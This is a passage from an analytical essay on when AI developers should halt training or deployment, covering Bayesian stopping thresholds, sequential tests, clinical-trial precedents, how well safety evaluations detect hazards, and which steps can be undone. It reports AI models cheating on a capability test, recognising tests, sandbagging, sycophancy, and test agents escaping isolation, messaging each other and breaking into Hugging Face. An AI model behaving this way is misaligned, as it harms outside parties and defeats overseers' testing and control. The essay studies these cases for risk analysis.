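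The prior probability matters just as much, and a low prior can justify demanding strong evidence. Suppose the hazard has a prior probability of 0.1% and everything else stays the same. The likelihood ratio must now exceed 999/99, or about 10, before the developer halts. The best criterion for the test with a d′ of 1.5 then raises a false alarm for about 1% of harmless models and catches only 21% of dangerous ones. Someone who thinks a hazard far-fetched is right to ignore results that would stop a more worried colleague, even if the two agree about the costs and about what the test measures, so they have to argue about the prior to settle their dispute.

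The example assumes that the developer knows both bell curves. It can estimate the curve for harmless models by testing many older ones, but it has few or no dangerous models to test, so the hit rate is largely a guess. The next section covers how well current tests work.

### When results arrive one at a time

The developer could also repeat a test until the answer is clear enough, rather than deciding after one result. The mathematician Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s how to do this with as few tests as possible. In his sequential probability ratio test, the developer multiplies together the likelihood ratios from each result and keeps testing until the product rises above an upper limit (hazard present) or falls below a lower one (hazard absent).

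For the test with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, each alarm multiplies the odds of a hazard by 4 and each test without an alarm divides them by 4, so the tester only has to track the difference between the two counts. If the tester stops when either count leads by three, the chance of a wrong answer is 1 in 65, or about 1.5%, and the procedure takes fewer than five tests on average. A tester who fixed the number of tests in advance and went with the majority would need 11 to be as reliable. Stopping at a lead of three takes fewer tests on average because the tester can stop after the first three if they agree.

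The upper and lower limits need not be equally far from the starting point. If the prior probability of the hazard is 2%, a lead of three alarms raises it to 57%. A developer with a 1% threshold should halt well before then, so it would set the upper limit much nearer than the lower one.

Wald assumed that the hazard is either present from the start or never present. That is reasonable for a finished model, but a model in training changes, and a dangerous ability may be absent in the first month and present in the third. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and can test each one to see whether the hazard has appeared yet.

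### A hazard that appears during training

The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved this problem in work that *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) dates to 1961, 1963 and 1978. He assumed that a change happens at an unknown moment, with the same chance at each step if it has not happened already. An observer sees noisy measurements and can raise an alarm at any time. In the form given in *Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control* (2020), the observer minimises the probability of a false alarm, meaning one raised before the change, plus a fixed penalty for every observation between the change and the alarm. Shiryaev proved that the best rule is to update the probability that the change has already happened after each measurement, and to raise the alarm the first time that probability goes above a certain threshold.

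At each checkpoint, the developer raises the running probability slightly to allow for the chance that the hazard has just appeared, then applies Bayes' rule to the new test result. Suppose the hazard has a 0.5% chance of appearing at each checkpoint, and the test again has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. An alarm at the first checkpoint brings the probability to about 2%. A second alarm in a row raises it to 9%, a third to 30%, and a fourth to more than 50%. If the first and third checkpoints raise alarms but the second does not, the probability after the third is only about 4%.

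The next table compares four simple rules, each of which halts after a given number of alarms in a row. Shiryaev's rule does somewhat better because it also gives some weight to alarms that are not consecutive, but the simple rules show the choice more clearly.

| Halt after | Probability of the hazard, if the alarms begin at the first checkpoint | Chance of at least one false halt in 20 safe checkpoints | Average number of checkpoints to a halt once the hazard is there |
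|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alarm | 2% | 99% | 1.3 |
| 2 in a row | 9% | 49% | 2.8 |
| 3 in a row | 30% | 11% | 4.8 |
| 4 in a row | 63% | 2% | 7.2 |

A developer that applied its one-off threshold of 1% at every checkpoint would halt at the first alarm. Over 20 safe checkpoints, it would almost certainly halt unnecessarily at least once, and would do so four times on average if it resumed after each halt. This policy might be right, but the one-off formula cannot show that, because it compares only halting now with never halting. The developer can also train to the next checkpoint and test again.

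The expected loss from waiting for another checkpoint depends on how fast the harm builds up. Suppose a hazard, if present, does 5 units of harm in each interval between checkpoints, and a false halt loses 1 unit. After one alarm, the probability of the hazard is 2%, so halting has an expected loss of 0.98 and waiting for one more checkpoint has an expected loss of about 0.1. If the alarm was false, there is an 80% chance that the next checkpoint will raise no alarm and the developer will avoid the halt. The developer should therefore wait, although 2% is twice its threshold for a one-off decision. After three alarms in a row, the expected loss is about 1.5 from waiting and only 0.7 from halting, so the developer should have halted by then at the latest. But if the hazard would do all 99 units of harm in the first interval, for instance because the model would break out of its test environment,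 waiting after the first alarm has an expected loss of about 2, and the developer should halt at once.

A threshold for repeated checks therefore has to be calculated for the whole sequence. It depends on how often the checks come, how quickly harm follows, and how bad a late halt is compared with a needless one. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that finding the threshold that gives exactly a chosen probability of false alarm usually takes numerical calculation, but that a simple rule can keep that probability within a chosen limit. For example, if the alarm is raised only when the running probability that the change has happened reaches 95%, at most 5% of alarms will be false. This rule suits an observer who cares mainly about avoiding false alarms, and few developers with a dangerous model should have that priority.

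OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts can be read as a crude answer to the same problem. It allows time for one quick check, after which the halt happens by default. Half an hour is a sensible wait if the harm takes days to build up, but a long one if the model is already attacking someone's computers.

The arithmetic in this example depends heavily on the assumption that false alarms at different checkpoints are independent. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so a badly worded question that sets off the alarm at one will probably do so at the next, and four alarms in a row may provide little more evidence than one. The developer can partly avoid this problem by using a different test for the second look. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Shiryaev's rule remains close to the best possible under much more general assumptions about the measurements,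 as long as the observer tolerates very few false alarms. Again, that condition is a poor fit for a developer with a low threshold.

### How clinical trials decide to stop

Medicine has long experience with repeated checks and irreversible harm. During a trial of a new drug, a committee of independent experts looks at the results every few months and can recommend stopping it. Each look adds a chance of mistaking luck for a real effect, so statisticians set stricter limits for each one to keep the total chance of a false conclusion at the planned level. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) advises that it is usually right to require less rigorous proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft meant to replace the 2006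 guidance, keeps this principle.

From 1993, for example, the Women's Health Initiative recruited 16,608 American women past the menopause and gave about half of them a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin, in the hope of preventing heart disease. Breast cancer was the main feared side effect. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Women's Health Initiative investigators, 2002) reports that the stopping limits allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit and a 5% chance of wrongly finding an increase in breast cancer. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) attributes the difference to the need to protect volunteers, who in a prevention trial are supposed to be healthy. The trial's monitoring committee would consider stopping for harm only if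 a combined index of all the serious outcomes also pointed to harm, which made it less likely that a chance result in one outcome would stop the trial.

By early 2000, the committee could see that women on hormones were having more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, but none of these increases had crossed its own limit. The committee had the participants told of the risk that year and again in 2001, and let the trial continue. In the spring of 2002, the increase in breast cancer crossed its limit, at 3.19 standard errors against a threshold of 2.32, and the combined index also indicated harm. The committee stopped the trial about three years early. Women on hormones had had 26% more breast cancer, or 8 extra cases a year for every 10,000 women.

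Part of the delay came from the monitoring plan. Its designers assumed the hormones would take years to act, so they gave early differences little weight, expecting them to be mostly chance. When harm did appear early, the main statistic was slow to reflect it, and the committee had to ask for a second one without the weights. A developer that discounts alarms early in a training run because it doesn't expect dangerous abilities until later is taking the same risk.

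Not every trial follows the principle that stopping for harm needs less evidence than stopping for benefit. The protocol of *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, a trial of new ways to shock a heart that standard shocks have failed to restart, allowed a stop for harm only if chance alone would produce so bad a result less than once in 2,000 times. According to *When enough is enough*, a trial of fluid treatment for critically ill children in Africa required "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that either treatment was better, though its committee did eventually stop the trial. The protocol of *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)* requires proof of harm beyond reasonable doubt, but also says the committee should bear the principle in mind.

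These exceptions may be less inconsistent than they look. A patient whose heart won't restart is very likely to die, so giving up a treatment that works would also lead to deaths, and a false halt is nearly as bad as a missed one. The FDA also accepts that a committee may need a more definite finding of harm before it stops a trial if the treatment seems to be helping with the main problem. An AI developer could make the same argument for a model that is already doing a great deal of good, but it would have to show that benefit with data, as a trial does for its main outcome.

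Trials support accepting a higher rate of false alarms for harm than for benefit, but they offer little guidance on how much higher. In the hormone trial, the permitted rate was only twice as high for harm as for benefit, while the best criterion in the example of 10,000 models had a false-alarm rate of 39%. Trial designers also fix error rates, which leave out the prior probability of harm. A Bayesian plan would instead set the probability of harm at which the trial stops. *Advantages of Bayesian monitoring methods in deciding whether and when to stop*, which discusses a trial of cooling for newborn babies, argues that this forces doctors and statisticians to think carefully about the threshold, which should arguably be lower for harm than for benefit. The same article suggests working out in advance which results would convince enthusiasts, sceptics and neutral doctors alike. For an AI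 developer whose staff disagree about the prior, that is probably more useful than trying to get them to agree on it.

Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) complain in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* that trial protocols often omit stopping guidelines or leave them vague. They recommend that investigators decide beforehand how to weigh benefits against hazards. The hormone trial's planners did this by inventing sets of interim results, some better and some worse than anyone expected, and asking each committee member whether they would stop, continue or be undecided. The planners then wrote statistical limits to match the answers. A developer could do the same with invented test reports before training starts, when nobody yet knows which answer would delay the product.

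## How well do present tests detect the hazards that would justify a halt?

The hit rate in the example of 10,000 models was invented. To measure a real one, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report the hit rate. Readers of a published safety test therefore have to judge it mostly from its design.

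### What a clean record rules out

Many safety tests send a model a long list of requests that it should refuse and count the harmful answers. If the model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3. So after n attempts with no harmful answers, a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 1% for 300 attempts. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports an operation with no complications so far.

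A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts will pass a 300-attempt test 97% of the time. If users then send it a million such requests a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures by measuring how likely each test request was to produce the bad behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of requests, and used this to forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the scale of the test.

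The next table shows how 300 attempts without a failure change a prior probability of 2%, assuming a harmless model never fails. The developer's halt threshold is again 1%.

| Failure rate of a dangerous model | Chance that it passes 300 attempts | Probability of the hazard after a pass | Clean attempts needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 70 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 1.5% | about 700 |
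| 0.01% | 97% | 1.9% | about 7,000 |
| 0.001% | 99.7% | 2.0% | about 70,000 |

Kaur makes a harder comparison, between a model that fails at the feared rate and one that fails half as often. If a missed halt is 100 times as bad as a false one and the two models are equally probable at the start, going ahead requires 915 attempts without a failure for a feared rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test sets in Kaur's review has 2,100 questions. Such sets are big enough to detect common failures but far too small for rare ones, and nobody has good measurements of how rare weapons-related failures are.

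The 3/n figure is an upper limit, so a developer should not use it as an estimate of the failure rate. After 300 clean attempts the limit is 1%, but someone who initially thought every failure rate equally likely would expect a rate of 1/302, or 0.33%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen for caution can backfire in later decision calculations, and recommends a prior that uses all the available information. Using the upper limit as the estimate would exaggerate the risk and lead to needless halts.

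Other errors make a clean record look better than it is. Test writers often produce many requests from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. In one of Kaur's examples, the 300 attempts come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family. They then count as only about 88 independent attempts, and the upper limit rises to about 3.4%. Test requests may also differ from real ones. Kaur compared two common test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test requests resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the real queries. This does not show that the tests are unlike real attacks, because most users are not attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that would settle the question.

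A better test can give a developer much more evidence than a longer one. Suppose, using Kaur's illustrative figures, that a team of expert attackers would break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If the team fails, the odds of danger drop by a factor of nine, and a prior of 2% becomes 0.2%. With a fixed list of requests and a feared rate of 0.1%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean attempts. But if the team would also break 85% of harmless models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. Companies that publish only an attack's success rate omit how often it would succeed on harmless models, so readers can't judge whether the test distinguishes them from dangerous ones. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, however many requests the experts send, because each request depends on the answers to earlier ones.

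All of this concerns failures that the testers thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when a developer has seen enough to conclude that a new kind of failure is unlikely. The method builds on an old way of estimating how many animal species remain unseen, and it stays valid even if the developer checks the result after every session. Li, Hays and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI programming assistants, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. Most of these failures were far from catastrophic, and a 10% limit would give little assurance if any of the unseen kinds were catastrophic.

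### A trial with laboratory novices

The hypothetical developer's doubtful test has a real counterpart in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

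Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main measure. The difference was not significant. But people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%. They also got further through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people succeeded, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

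The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at such low success rates. Its planners had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the observed rates, it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Suppose the hypothetical developer fears a model that roughly doubles a novice's chances, and initially puts the probability of this at 2%. Such a trial will find "no significant difference" 64% of the time if the model does this, and about 95% of the time if it makes no difference. That finding therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, and lowers the probability to 1.4%, at which the developer should still halt. The trial's numbers give more information than whether the difference was significant, and the answer depends on which numbers the developer uses.

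| What the developer takes from the trial | Likelihood ratio, doubling against no effect | Probability of the hazard, from a prior of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| "No significant difference" | 0.67 | 1.4% |
| Four successes against five | about 0.4 | 0.9% |
| The pooled estimate for all tasks | about 0.9 | 1.8% |

The last row treats the pooled estimate as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is a rough approximation. It is probably the best of the three because it uses the most data, although the researchers did not plan the pooled analysis in advance. By the same calculation, the result would be about ten times less likely if the true effect were a tripling than if there were no effect. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large advantage, but almost no evidence about whether they gave a moderate one. How reassuring that is depends on how much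 harm a moderate advantage would do. The trial also cannot show how much later models would help novices.

### Scoring a model that cheats

Other tests measure a model's general capability, because some hazards, such as a model that does AI research without people, require great ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled people. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

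| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

No scoring rule is clearly right, because a model that steals the answer shows a skill that should worry a safety team without showing that it can do the task. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. That was reasonable, but the time-horizon test contributed little to the verdict. METR also noted that OpenAI had a legal right to review the report before publication, but said it changed no conclusions as a result.

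METR has since lengthened the test. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models did much worse where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

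Measuring the effect of AI on research inside a company is no easier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding from November that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the index behind this estimate covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real gain, though further automation could make the estimate too low. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's own estimate six weeks earlier had been "at least" 1.5 times.

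### Abilities that tests miss

A model may score poorly on a test because the testers did not bring out its best performance. Testers call the effort to do this "elicitation", which can involve better instructions, software tools or extra training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR on some multi-step tasks in which differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. A developer that tests in a hurry may therefore underestimate what its model can do.

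Models can recognise that they are being tested, which may also make the results unreliable. METR observed Sol reasoning about its test environment. A dangerous model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test is nearly as likely to produce a clean result as a safe one, even if the test includes more requests of the same kind. For this reason, METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and said that it might worry more about a later model that showed much less.

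Researchers have tried to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Training a model on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability every time, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so a jump in performance was not proof of sandbagging. The method may still suit a developer that only wants to know what its model can do, since it can reveal abilities without showing whether the model was hiding them.

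An earlier theoretical model shows how gaps in testing raise the chance of missing a danger. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) places dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and gives tests a detection rate at each level. If a system's true level is above a danger threshold, the chance that every test above the threshold misses this is e^(−S), where S is the total detection rate over the levels between the threshold and the true level.

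If the threshold is at level 5 and a system has reached level 10, a steady detection rate of 0.5 per level makes S 2.5, and the tests miss the crossing about 8% of the time. If the testers run out of money at level 6 and the rate above it drops to 0.1, S falls to 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to 41%. If the threshold itself lies well above level 6, the chance of a miss exceeds 80%. Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, assumed that tests never raise false alarms, and found it hard to work out a detection rate from published evaluations. Later work, such as Kaur's and the sandbagging game, offers better ways to think about misses but no general figure for how often real tests miss a dangerous ability.

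### Tests that exaggerate the danger

Developers often test models with their safeguards switched off, and participants in the laboratory trial used models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. This is the right test for a developer worried about theft of the weights. If a developer is deciding whether to sell access through its own servers, the test overstates the danger unless the developer also accounts for how often the safeguards would fail.

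Written tests also seem to exaggerate the hazard. AI models do better than experts on some written biology tests, yet they gave the novices modest help at most, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Before the trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, against 12% of the other group. A developer that based its prior estimate of the hazard on these forecasts would have started too high. However, the trial's artificial conditions could bias its results in either direction. It supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, but its participants had only four hours of training in using AI.

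Naam makes a similar case about AI ability in general in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from internal data published by OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. This is a good reason to discount forecasts of fully automated research, which involves a lot of untidy work and judgement, but a weaker reason to discount hazards such as computer intrusion. Success at intrusion is easy to check, and tasks of that kind are the ones models learn best and tests measure best.

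### When a test cannot change the decision

Kaur's figures for a set of 520 requests show that some test results provide little evidence. If a dangerous model fails once in 1,000 attempts and an acceptable one fails once in 2,000, a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 and a single harmful answer has one of 1.54. The table applies both ratios to two developers who share a threshold of 1% and differ only in their priors.

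| Prior probability | After a clean record | After one harmful answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 3.0% | Halt either way |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.8% | Continue either way |

Each developer would have made the same choice without the test. The clean record is too weak to justify the first developer going ahead, though it may be tempted to cite it, and the harmful answer is too weak to justify the second stopping, though it may face calls to do so. To change its decision, the first developer needs a result with a likelihood ratio below 0.49, and the second needs one above 2.

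The exception is when the question is whether the model can produce the dangerous answer at all, not how often. One dangerous answer that testers can reproduce shows that it can, but no number of clean attempts can prove that it can't. Whether a 520-request test is worth running therefore depends on which question matters for the halt decision, and the developer should settle that before seeing the results.

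## Which steps in AI work cannot be undone?

A developer whose tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous may still be right to take the next step if it can undo that step when trouble appears. A step is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects without unacceptable expense or harm. Most steps in AI work are partly reversible, so it is useful to ask what the developer can undo, how quickly, and which effects would remain.

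### How withdrawal limits the loss

The halt threshold is c / (eL), where L is the loss to expect if the hazard is real and work continues. If the developer can withdraw the model, L no longer includes all the harm the model could ever do. It is only

harm per day × days until withdrawal + harm that continues afterwards + cost of withdrawing

Suppose a halt causes a loss of 1 unit and would prevent all the harm from a dangerous model. If nobody stopped the model, it would do 100 units of harm over 1,000 days, or 0.1 a day. Withdrawing it also causes a loss of 1 unit, because the developer must then do the postponed safety work while the model is out of service.

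| When the developer withdraws the model | Loss if the hazard is real | Halt threshold |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 days | 1.3 | 77% |
| After 30 days | 4 | 25% |
| After 300 days | 31 | 3% |
| Never | 100 | 1% |

The model is equally dangerous in every row, but a developer that can withdraw it within days can reasonably go ahead on evidence that should stop another developer from publishing the weights.

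The high thresholds apply only if harm builds up evenly and stops when the model is withdrawn. If someone gets help from the model in its first three days and later uses that help to cause 20 units of harm, the loss is 21.3 and the threshold falls below 5%. Being able to switch the model off is a much weaker safeguard than it seems for weapons, where one conversation may provide enough help.

### Training runs

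A training run is the easiest step to undo. The developer can stop it almost immediately and resume later from a saved checkpoint, losing time and the use of expensive chips but not the work already done. The developer can also restrict access to the weights or delete them. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model mainly responsible.

Deleting a model works only if the developer knows where every copy is. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that deletion also leaves behind the knowledge of how to make the model. That knowledge is spread over code, documents and people's memories, and it can leak through a conversation or a conference talk. It also grows. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At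 that rate, a run that needs $100 million of computing today would need about $35 million a year from now. A developer can therefore remake a model it deleted by mistake, which also means that deleting a model out of fear only delays its return.

### Internal use and the attack on Hugging Face

A company can quickly withdraw a model from its own staff. But the code the model wrote stays in the company's software, and the model's influence remains in any later model it helped train, so someone has to find and check all of this.

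Testing is also internal use, and it can affect outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other people. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
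|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
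| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were on the internet, and by then the break-in had been over for six days. It had also passed up chances to halt. The advice of 27 June was understandable, because a test of hacking skill will inevitably produce activity that looks like hacking, so such an alert is weak evidence. The evidence of 5 July was much stronger. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests within two days, but the leaders handling the response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other, although another team had seen some of this activity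 in May. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

OpenAI's monitors, which read models' written reasoning, were not running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour.

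Hugging Face can replace stolen passwords and rebuild its servers. It has less control over the copies of four private code repositories that the agents downloaded. Agents also copied some of its private test data into a public dataset, and anyone who downloaded that data while it was public may still have it.

Outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) confirmed the scale of the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how their test was scored. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings and the late detection relies on what OpenAI reported.

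Other companies have had similar surprises. KTVU lists break-ins by models from Google, Meta and Anthropic during security tests. Anthropic did not know its model had hacked three organisations until staff reviewed 141,000 test runs. A developer deciding whether a test is worth running should therefore consider the possible harm to outsiders as well as the time it takes.

### Access through the developer's servers

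When customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it in hours or days. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. It had finished doing so for free users by the next day, with paying users to follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

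Rolling back the GPT‑4o update could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If a week with the update had led one user in a million to do something they regretted, that would have been 500 people. Even a few days' exposure can therefore add up to a large loss.

Withdrawing a model can also cut off more people than intended. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials cited national security but gave no specific details in their letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned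 the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers had lost the models for nearly three weeks, though they could still use Anthropic's older ones.

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that can update its service with cheap, reversible patches or with costlier changes that are harder to undo, such as a new underlying model. The paper predicts that the company will publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major change. This prediction is theoretical, but if real companies behave this way, outsiders will have less information just before the changes whose mistakes are hardest to correct.

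Customers who use a model through a server can also train an imitation on its answers, and that imitation remains after their access ends. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counts this among the ways to steal a model, although the experts it interviewed were very unsure how well it works.

### Stolen weights

If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer cannot withdraw that copy, log what people ask it or block dangerous requests. The developer may not know about the theft. According to RAND's study of how to protect weights, most intrusions by the most capable attackers go undiscovered for years.

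The thief also avoids most of the expense. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief also needs to know the model's basic structure, but RAND considers that harder to protect than the weights and thinks a thief might work it out from the weights.

RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against other targets. They include exploiting software faults, stealing passwords, bribing staff and tampering with suppliers' products. Strong protection against one does not make up for weakness against another. Because weight files are so large, a developer can watch for anyone moving them, and RAND recommends keeping all copies in a few closely monitored places. Its study defines five levels of security. The third should stop criminal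 gangs and disloyal employees. The fifth, which nobody could reach in 2024, could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

The experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the third level would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading AI companies at roughly the third level now. If that is right, a developer that trains a very dangerous model could lose it to a determined government.

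The risk of theft alone can justify a halt before training. Suppose a halt causes a loss of 1, theft of a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, and the chance of theft is 5%. The expected loss from a dangerous model is then 5, even if the developer never releases it, so a halt is justified when the chance that the model would be dangerous is above 20%.

### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights is the least reversible step because anyone can then get them without having to steal them. RAND adds that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. The developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it.

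An early leak had the same effect. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta could not get the copies back. RAND treats such leaks as irreversible. It counts one definite and one arguable leak among leading models, citing press reports on LLaMA and on a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in 2024.

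Anyone who has a published model's weights can train the model further, and researchers have repeatedly shown that a modest amount of extra training can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A developer deciding whether to publish a model should therefore estimate the hazard from what the model can do without safeguards.

### Severe, irreversible or hard to notice

The cases above differ in how much harm they did, how much of it could be undone, and how soon anyone noticed. People often treat the first two as the same by using "catastrophic" and "irreversible" interchangeably.

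| Case | Harm | Could the developer take it back? | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Slight for most users, perhaps serious for a few | Yes, except for what users had already done | About 3 days |
| LLaMA leak | Limited, as far as anyone knows | No | Days |
| Hugging Face attack | Limited | Partly | 11 days |
| Theft of a very dangerous model by a state | Possibly enormous | No | Perhaps years |

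In the loss formula, severity sets the harm per day, the time to notice makes up most of the days until withdrawal, and irreversibility determines how much harm continues after withdrawal. An irreversible step can be fairly harmless, as the LLaMA leak seems to have been, so irreversibility alone does not give a developer a reason to halt.

Each part of the loss also needs a different remedy. In the earlier example, a monitoring system that cuts the time to withdrawal from 300 days to 30 raises the halt threshold from 3% to 25%, so a developer with such a system can accept much more doubt about its model. The same system barely helps a developer that has published its weights, because knowing about the harm does not help the developer end it.

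### What a halt cannot give back

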